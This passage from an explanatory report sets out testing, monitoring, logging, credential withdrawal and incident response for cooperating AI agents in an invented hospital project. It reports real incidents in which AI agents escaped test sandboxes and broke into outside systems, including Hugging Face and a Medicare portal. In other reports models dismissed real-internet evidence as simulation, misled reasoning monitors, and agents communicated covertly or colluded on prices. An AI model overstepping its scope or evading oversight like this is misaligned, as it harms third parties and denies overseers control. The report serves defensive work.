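Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each task has a solution and to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision. Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, said the testing partner had changed its processes, according to Telecom Talk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts.

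Several developers used the same tester, Irregular, so one mistake affected them all. Google's incident happened in May, but Irregular didn't tell the affected laboratories about the fault until late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google argued that it didn't need to announce the incident because Gemini had stopped and its safety checks had worked. A partner would still want to know, since the same open connection could let out a model that didn't stop.

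Irregular describes the disclosures as one underlying issue that began with a single test scenario. Anthropic's account doesn't fit this well, because its first three incidents involved three different scenarios. A critic told The Record that a common cause doesn't turn several incidents into one. Irregular's recommendation that organisations agree in advance on how to share transcripts after an incident is more useful. The hospital project could do this by deciding when the joint monitor may open the full logs.

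In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, but it now thinks the models were too ready to interpret evidence of the real internet as part of a simulation, and too willing to risk harm to finish a task. When its researchers reran one case with clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. But in another case, Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. A clear scope therefore helps, but the network still has to be closed.

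Some tests need an open network. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access, and they took unauthorised actions online in 10 of the 122 tests, according to Eastern Eye's *After Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta says its AI hacked another company's system*. The models exceeded the scope of their tasks, a limit that only live monitoring could have enforced.

Anthropic has since checked whether its new monitors would have caught the earlier incidents. Those that block actions as they happen caught them reliably, but those that read the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation misled them too. The local monitor in the hospital project should therefore compare the agent's actions with the records and destinations it is allowed to use, and give little weight to the agent's explanation.

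## Testing the joined system, monitoring it and withdrawing access

A monitor that checks one agent's actions can stop a request for a forbidden record, but not a failure caused by how agents affect each other when each is following its own rules.

### Why agents that pass alone can fail together

Suppose the agents in the invented hospital project send the hospital's gateway eight requests a second, and the gateway can answer ten. An agent that gets no reply within 30 seconds sends its request again. The company tested its agents against a simulated gateway that replied quickly, and the hospital tested its gateway with programs that never resend a request. Both tests passed, but neither included repeated requests.

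A faulty disk delays replies by a minute. The agents start sending every request at least twice, so at least 16 arrive each second and the queue grows by at least six a second. Replacing the disk doesn't stop the growth, because the queue itself now delays replies, so the agents keep resending requests.

Neither organisation could easily have found this alone. The hospital won't share a copy of its systems, the company won't share its model, and the university sees traffic without knowing what either side will do next. Reid and colleagues call this the joint evaluation gap. No participant sees enough of its partners' agents to imitate them accurately, and testing each agent separately misses failures of the joined system.

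A pass also applies only to the versions that the members tested. Five agents with three versions each can be combined in 243 ways. The members can't test every combination, but whenever an agent changes, they can repeat the tests that involve it.

### A test sequence

The members can start cheaply and add realism in stages, so that most faults appear before any patient's record is at stake.

| Stage | What runs | What the members look for |
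|---|---|---|
| **Simulated partners** | One member's agent, with imitations of the others | Mistakes it can fix alone |
| **Shared sandbox** | A few real agents from each member, with invented records | Misunderstandings between agents |
| **Injected faults** | The same agents, with late, lost or repeated messages | Failures that grow or don't stop |
| **Compromised member** | The same agents, one of which acts for an attacker | How far the attack gets, and who notices |
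| **Limited opening** | The live system, with a few real records | Anything the sandbox left out |

For the first stage, Reid and colleagues suggest testing against a range of plausible partners. The easiest partner to build is a copy of one's own agent, but a copy has the same misunderstandings. If the company's agent takes "deadline" to mean the time to start sending, its copy will too, and the test will pass. The imitation partners should therefore include slow, confused and hostile ones, preferably written by someone who didn't build the agent.

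Starting with a few agents in the sandbox makes a misunderstanding easier to trace. Three agents form only three pairs, which people can watch closely, while 20 agents form 190. But the runaway queue appears only under load, so the members have to add agents before they move on. They must also check the sandbox's isolation before each run, because testers' open networks let models reach real companies in 2026.

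Testers should include faults that affect the safeguards. They might switch off the service that reports withdrawn credentials, or set one member's clock ten minutes slow so that it accepts expired tokens. They should inject one fault at a time at first, or they won't know which one caused a failure.

To test for a compromised member, one organisation makes its agent behave as if an attacker controlled it. The people who watch the monitors shouldn't know when this will happen, though someone in each organisation must know and be able to stop the test. The results also give an estimate of *r*, the chance that a partner's breach crosses the link. If the attack crosses in six of 30 independent attempts, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 39%. This estimate is imprecise but better than a guess, and it covers only the kinds of attack that the testers tried.

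Access might start with ten real records, then expand to 50 and finally to all 500, with a doctor checking every finding. Success with the first ten would be weak evidence about rare failures, because even an agent that fails 26% of the time would complete ten tasks without a failure about one time in 20. After 300 clean runs, the members could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 1%, provided the runs were independent and resembled the real work. Early on, the doctor's checks and the small number of records protect the patients.

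### What joint exercises have tested

Governments have already tested agents together, though they haven't tested a joined system. Their network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members confirmed the change of name and mandate after meeting in San Diego in December, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

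*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the network's third exercise. The network first published the results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). One strand covered cybersecurity. The other gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages to see whether they would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but led the agent to planted text, or left out something it needed to know, such as which of two people with the same name should get an email. The tools were simulated, so a mistake couldn't hurt anyone.

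On average across the languages, the larger model passed about 46% of the tasks and the smaller one about 23%. An agent could fail by doing harm, by refusing a harmless task or by being unable to carry one out, so the larger model didn't necessarily do harm in the 54% of tasks it failed. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed in execution. Each combination of model and language had only one run, and a gap of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

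The exercise is more useful for showing that models can misjudge test results. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and people then judged it independently. Depending on the language, one model disagreed with the people on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. The models were usually more lenient. In one case, a model recorded that an agent had begun a malicious task but still classified the outcome as an outright refusal. The hospital project shouldn't let a model alone decide whether a joint test has passed.

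Singapore and South Korea then tested whether two institutes would get the same result. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 ordinary office and personal tasks with no attacker. Each institute designed six tasks and built its own working version of all 12. Both used the same three agent models, judge and criteria, and ran each task ten times per model. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent did everything correctly and handled all the data safely.

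| | Singapore's version | Korea's version |
|---|---|---|
| **Singapore's tasks, model A** | 17% | 15% |
| **Singapore's tasks, model B** | 58% | 35% |
| **Singapore's tasks, model C** | 23% | 27% |
| **Korea's tasks, model A** | 21% | 20% |
| **Korea's tasks, model B** | 36% | 32% |
| **Korea's tasks, model C** | 19% | 18% |

Most of the pairs are close, but model B did far better on Singapore's tasks in Singapore's version. It behaved safely in 100% and 98% of runs in the two versions, so the difference came from how often it finished the work correctly. When a partner reports that its agent passed, the result may therefore depend as much on the partner's test environment as on the agent.

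Models could also complete a task correctly without protecting data. In one task, a pushy customer asked about a late laptop and demanded details of the supplier. In Singapore's version, models A and C met every criterion for correctness, but none of their runs was fully safe.

An agent can look safe because it never reaches the risky step. Baek and colleagues excluded safety checks that didn't apply for this reason, and counted them separately. For model C on Korea's tasks, the excluded checks made up 2.5% of the total in Singapore's version and 19% in Korea's. The hospital should ask for the same count in any joint test. It can also word its criteria as narrow yes-or-no questions, as the institutes did. "No API keys were disclosed in any email" leaves a judge less room for error than "no sensitive information was disclosed".

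In both exercises, some agents seemed aware of being in a simulation, and such agents may behave differently when the records are real. This is a good reason to open the live system slowly, even after a perfect result in the sandbox.

Neither exercise had agents from different members work together. In the closest task, an agent had to pass a customer's request to two outside partners without giving one the customer's name or the other the contract terms. But the partners were only message channels, so neither replied or tried to get more information.

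A planned British project would close this gap. ARIA intends to run an Arena, under its Scaling Trust programme, in which agents from different teams deal with each other live. Each agent scores points for completing an assigned task and following a set of security policies. Red-team entrants try only to make the other agent break its policies. ARIA plans to enter its own agents as a baseline, take a snapshot of the results every quarter and award prizes. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice seeking a partner to build the Arena, gave the planned launch date as the third quarter of 2026.

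Scoring both usefulness and security is sensible, since an agent that refuses everything would win if only security were scored. Prizes may attract better attackers than a hospital could hire. However, ARIA's documents describe plans, not results, and a public contest can't include the hospital's gateway or its partners' private agents. In September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* still called for sandboxes for testing how agents behave with other systems, so for now the three organisations would have to build their own.

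### Logs that fit together

Once the system is live, the members need records that an investigator can combine. Each member logs what happens on its own machines and tags every entry for a given task with the same task number, which all members share. Here is part of an invented log for task 4471.

| Time | Whose log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Company | Diagnostic agent asks its helper to read record 245 |
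| 14:02:11 | University | Job sends one message to the hospital |
| 14:02:11 | Hospital | Helper reads record 245 |
| 14:02:19 | Hospital | Helper reads record 246 |

The last entry has no match in the other two logs. Either the company and the university both failed to record something, or someone elsewhere used the helper's credential. The hospital can find this mismatch only by joining the logs, because its own log contains two permitted requests. The clocks also have to agree, because if the hospital's clock ran a minute slow, its helper would appear to have read the record before anyone asked it to.

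Each member signs its entries, so that it can't quietly change them after an incident. But a signature proves less than people may assume.

| Question | What a signed entry shows | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| **Has anyone altered it?** | No, provided the signing key is safe | Hardware that doesn't release the key |
| **Did the event happen?** | Only that the signer recorded it | A signed receipt from the other side |
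| **Is anything missing?** | Nothing | A chain of entries, with outside witnesses |
| **Who was behind it?** | Which credential someone used | The principal's own records |

Reid and colleagues point out that signing a record of events commits the signer to its accuracy but doesn't make it accurate.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* puts a fingerprint of the previous log entry into each new one to detect missing entries. If someone deletes an entry from the middle, the next fingerprint no longer matches. In a short test, the software caught altered entries and forged signatures but missed deletions from the end of the log, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. Someone with the organisation's signing key could also write a completely new history that passed every check.

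Outside witnesses would make both kinds of tampering harder. Every hour, the hospital could send its partners the number of entries in its log and the latest fingerprint. If it reported 8,412 entries at 14:00 and later produced a log with only 8,300 entries up to that time, the partners would know that 112 were missing. The hospital could still delete entries made since the last report, so reporting more often gives more protection.

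The paper's design logs only the actions it allows, so a run of refused requests, often the earliest sign of an attack, would leave no trace. It also stores the details of each action as plain fingerprints, so someone could work out those details by guessing, as easily as they could hospital numbers. The hospital should log refusals and mix a secret random number into each fingerprint.

### Patterns that no member sees alone

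Joined logs help reconstruct a single task, but some failures appear only in measurements across the whole population of agents, such as the total number of refusals or the number of agents that change course at the same moment.

Suppose ten hospital groups have joined the project, and each normally refuses two requests a day. One Tuesday, each refuses five. If refusals are independent, a single hospital group would see five or more by chance about once every 19 days, so nobody raises an alarm. But the total is 50 when the members would expect 20, and the odds of that by chance are far below one in a million. Somebody may be trying the same trick on all ten, or a faulty update may have reached them all, and the members would need to investigate to find out which.

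In another example, several shops' agents might each learn that every rival matches a price cut and that rivals often match a rise. Prices would then settle above the competitive level without the agents exchanging any messages. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which margins in markets with two or three sellers rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing software, which wasn't based on language models. Such an arrangement couldn't be detected from message logs, but it might be detected by comparing all the sellers' prices.

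Agents can also do damage by acting alike. If thousands of shopping agents switch to the cheapest supplier, that supplier may raise its price in response to the demand, and the agents will all leave for the next one. Reid and colleagues recommend measuring this mass switching and slowing or pausing the agents when it passes a limit. In this project, the equivalent would be agents all rushing to the computing cluster with the shortest queue.

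An alarm of this kind is a reason to investigate but is seldom proof of wrongdoing. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* flagged any request that collected private data from two offices, because two colluding agents could combine the data into a profile. It didn't block these requests, because ordinary work across offices looked the same.

An organisation that owns every agent may still not see the pattern in time. METR's investigation of a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Traffic between agents that should be isolated is simple to count, and any amount is unacceptable.

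### The objection that monitoring exposes trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to refuse to pool their logs. A competitor that sees when a company's agents are busy and who they deal with could work out who the company's customers are. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* concedes that its certificates and logs may expose business relationships and communication patterns, even if they contain no message content. Shared monitoring could also cause the harm it is meant to detect. If rival shops can see each other's current prices and sales, their agents have even better information for keeping prices high.

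One reply is that most measures need only totals, not logs. With the masking method used in federated learning, ten hospitals could learn that they had refused 50 requests between them without revealing any one hospital's figure. They would open the detailed records only after an alarm, and only for the relevant hours. However, a member could lie about its figure, and the masking would hide the lie. The method also needs at least three members.

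The members could instead appoint a neutral monitor that sees everyone's figures and reports only alarms. It could check suspicious figures against the logs, and competitors would never see each other's data. But an intruder who broke into the monitor would learn about every member, so it should keep detailed figures for days rather than years.

A company might still prefer to share nothing, and that should be its choice when only its own data is at risk. Its case for refusing is weaker when outsiders bear the harm, as customers do when agents collude to raise prices. Reid and colleagues point out that successful collusion is profitable for the organisations whose agents collude. Those organisations can't be expected to volunteer the evidence, so the common rules have to require it.

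The objection has little force in the hospital project because the three parties don't compete and need only a few numbers from each other: requests sent, requests refused, messages outside the agreed channels and records read. It would have more force if a second diagnostic company joined.

### How much an agent can do after trust ends

When monitoring does reveal a problem, the members have to cut off access quickly. The most an agent can do in the meantime is easy to calculate:

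Calls after trust ends = calls per second × seconds until the last credential stops working

At two calls a second, an agent with a new 60-minute token could make 7,200 calls before the token expired. If the hospital's systems act on a notice of withdrawal within 30 seconds, the agent could make up to 60.

Delegation can greatly lengthen the delay between withdrawing trust and ending access. Suppose the hospital stops trusting the company at 12:00, just after an agent received a 60-minute token. At 12:59, the agent passes its authority to a helper, which gets a new 60-minute token. At 13:58, the helper passes that authority to a second helper, whose token lasts until 14:58. Access continues for nearly three hours after the hospital withdrew its trust, even though every token is within the 60-minute limit.

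| Arrangement | Longest access | Calls at two a second |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice that works within 30 seconds** | 30 seconds | 60 |
| **Five-minute token, no notice** | 5 minutes | 600 |
| **60-minute token, no notice** | 60 minutes | 7,200 |
| **60-minute token passed on twice, with a fresh 60 minutes each time** | Nearly 3 hours | Nearly 21,600 |
| **60-minute token passed on twice, capped by the first token's expiry** | 60 minutes | 7,200 |

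The cap prevents a delegated token from outliving the one it came from, but it doesn't limit how fast agents can make calls. An agent with ten helpers, each making two calls a second, could make 72,000 calls in the hour. The hospital therefore also needs to limit the total calls for each task. If the study has 500 records, a limit of 1,000 calls leaves room for every agent to retry and would still stop ten helpers running at that rate after about 50 seconds.

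A fast notice doesn't make short tokens unnecessary. Suppose notices arrive within 30 seconds 99% of the time and otherwise get lost, which leaves a 60-minute token running until it expires. The average number of calls is

0.99 × 60 + 0.01 × 7,200 = 131.4

More than half of this comes from the one notice in 100 that fails. With five-minute tokens, the average falls to 65.4. But agents must then renew their tokens 12 times as often, and all work stops if the server that issues them is down for more than five minutes. A medical study can tolerate such a stoppage, but an emergency ward might not.

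These figures assume that every system applies the notice. In the simulation for *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, the share of a compromised partner's attacks that were stopped rose from 37% to 93% when others refused to deal with it. Most of the remaining 7% came from trials in which no judge gave a verdict. The paper didn't measure how long recovery takes after an organisation withdraws a stolen key and issues a new one. The hospital can find out by withdrawing a test credential without warning, continuing to make calls with it and timing how long it takes for every system to refuse them.

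The calculation also starts only when somebody decides to end the trust, which may be long after the agent began to misbehave.

### Two notifications in 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents show how long this can take. In June, its agents accessed an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In July, agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face.

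| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | 11–13 July | June |
| **OpenAI's discovery** | 20 July | August |
| **How the incident came out** | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July | OpenAI notified the government in September |
| **Detailed reports** | 26 August | |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI's technical report dates that finding to 20 July, when the company moved to contain the agents. A rule requiring an agent's owner to report what it discovers would not have helped before then. Hugging Face needed a fast way to ask the likely owners whether the agents were theirs, and those owners should have been required to search their logs and answer. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their reports 37 days after the finding. That seems reasonable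 for a careful account, but a partner with open connections couldn't wait that long.

In the Medicare case, the warning had to go the other way, from OpenAI to the government. At least a month passed before OpenAI discovered the access, and at least nine weeks before it told the government. At two calls a second, an agent could make more than ten million calls in nine weeks. Nothing suggests that this happened, but even a 30-second cut-off that works perfectly is little help until someone knows to use it.

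Legal deadlines don't fill this gap. Australian law gives an organisation that suspects a serious breach of personal information up to 30 days to assess it. European law generally requires an organisation to tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach. Both periods start when the organisation holding the data suspects or learns of the breach, so they may not begin while only the agent's owner knows.

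Research federations have a more useful rule in Sirtfi, an incident response standard that universities can declare they follow. Members publish a security contact, help each other with incidents, keep logs with accurate times and follow the Traffic Light Protocol's labels for how information may be shared. The second version, from 2022, also requires a member to notify other participants' security contacts when its investigation suggests that those participants are involved.

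That threshold is much better than waiting for proof. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to contact the portal's operator as soon as its August investigation pointed there. But Sirtfi sets no deadline in hours and covers only its own participants. It also couldn't have shortened the weeks before OpenAI noticed anything.

The hospital project could keep Sirtfi's threshold and add times:

- **Within one hour of suspicion**, a member telephones every partner that may be involved and gives the task number, the credential, the times and what to block.
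- **Within four hours of a partner's question**, a member searches its logs and says whether the activity was its own, or what it still has to check.
- **Within 24 hours**, it reports what it knows about the data and systems involved, even if the answer is incomplete.
- **Within 30 days**, it sends a full account with the relevant logs.

These deadlines are a suggestion, and a small university might need someone on call to meet them. They will also produce false alarms, so the agreement should state that an early warning isn't an admission of fault, or lawyers will delay the warnings. For incidents at organisations outside the project, the company should publish a contact anyone can use and treat the owner of any system its agents reach as it would a partner.

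### Suspension, return and re-admission

Suppose the joined logs show that the diagnostic agent's helper has read records that nobody asked it to read. The hospital doesn't yet know whether the cause is a thief, planted text or a fault in the logs. It can suspend one agent, every agent that uses the same model, or the whole company. A stolen key for one helper justifies suspending only that helper. If the thief might have the key that issues the company's certificates, the hospital has to suspend the whole company, because the thief could create new agents faster than anyone could block them.

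The procedure might run as follows:

1. **Stop.** The hospital's deputy on call cancels the credentials and closes the gateway to the affected agents. The university stops the job, including any helpers and scheduled tasks. Someone writes down the time.
2. **Check.** The hospital makes a test call with a cancelled credential to every system that accepted it. A suspension counts as complete only when they all refuse.
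3. **Warn.** The hospital telephones its partners, and they warn any of their own partners that may be affected.
4. **Preserve.** All three members copy their logs and exchange the latest fingerprints. The university keeps a sealed copy of the job's storage before it runs its usual clean-up, which would otherwise destroy the evidence.
5. **Carry on without the agent.** Doctors go back to reviewing cases themselves, using the arrangement that the hospital prepared before it connected.
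6. **Decide.** Within a set period, such as ten days, the members' named officers choose between re-admission and exit. If they need longer, they give the company a reason and a new date, so that a suspension can't turn into an expulsion that nobody decided on.

Access should be quick to restore after a false alarm. If the extra reads turn out to be an error in the company's log, the hospital can issue new credentials the same day.

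On exit, the company removes its model from the cluster, the university recovers its machines and wipes them once investigators no longer need the evidence, and the hospital has its records returned or destroyed. The hospital also deletes the company's issuer from its list of trust anchors, because if it cancelled only the agents' tokens, the company could still use the issuer to vouch for new agents. The members then rerun the check on combined permissions and look for forgotten accounts, network routes and test keys from the project.

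To be re-admitted, the company has to explain the cause of the failure, replace every key the intruder could have reached, and show that the repaired agent passes the test that would have caught the failure. If no such test existed, the members write one. They also repeat the compromised-member test, because repairing one agent can change how the others react.

At least one of the officers who approve the agent's return should have no project that depends on it, since the researchers will want their agent back. The agent then starts again with ten records and five-minute tokens, and a doctor checks every finding. Its limits rise only after it meets conditions that the members wrote down before it returned. If nobody can establish the cause, the hospital should either keep the agent out or limit it to records whose misuse the hospital could tolerate.
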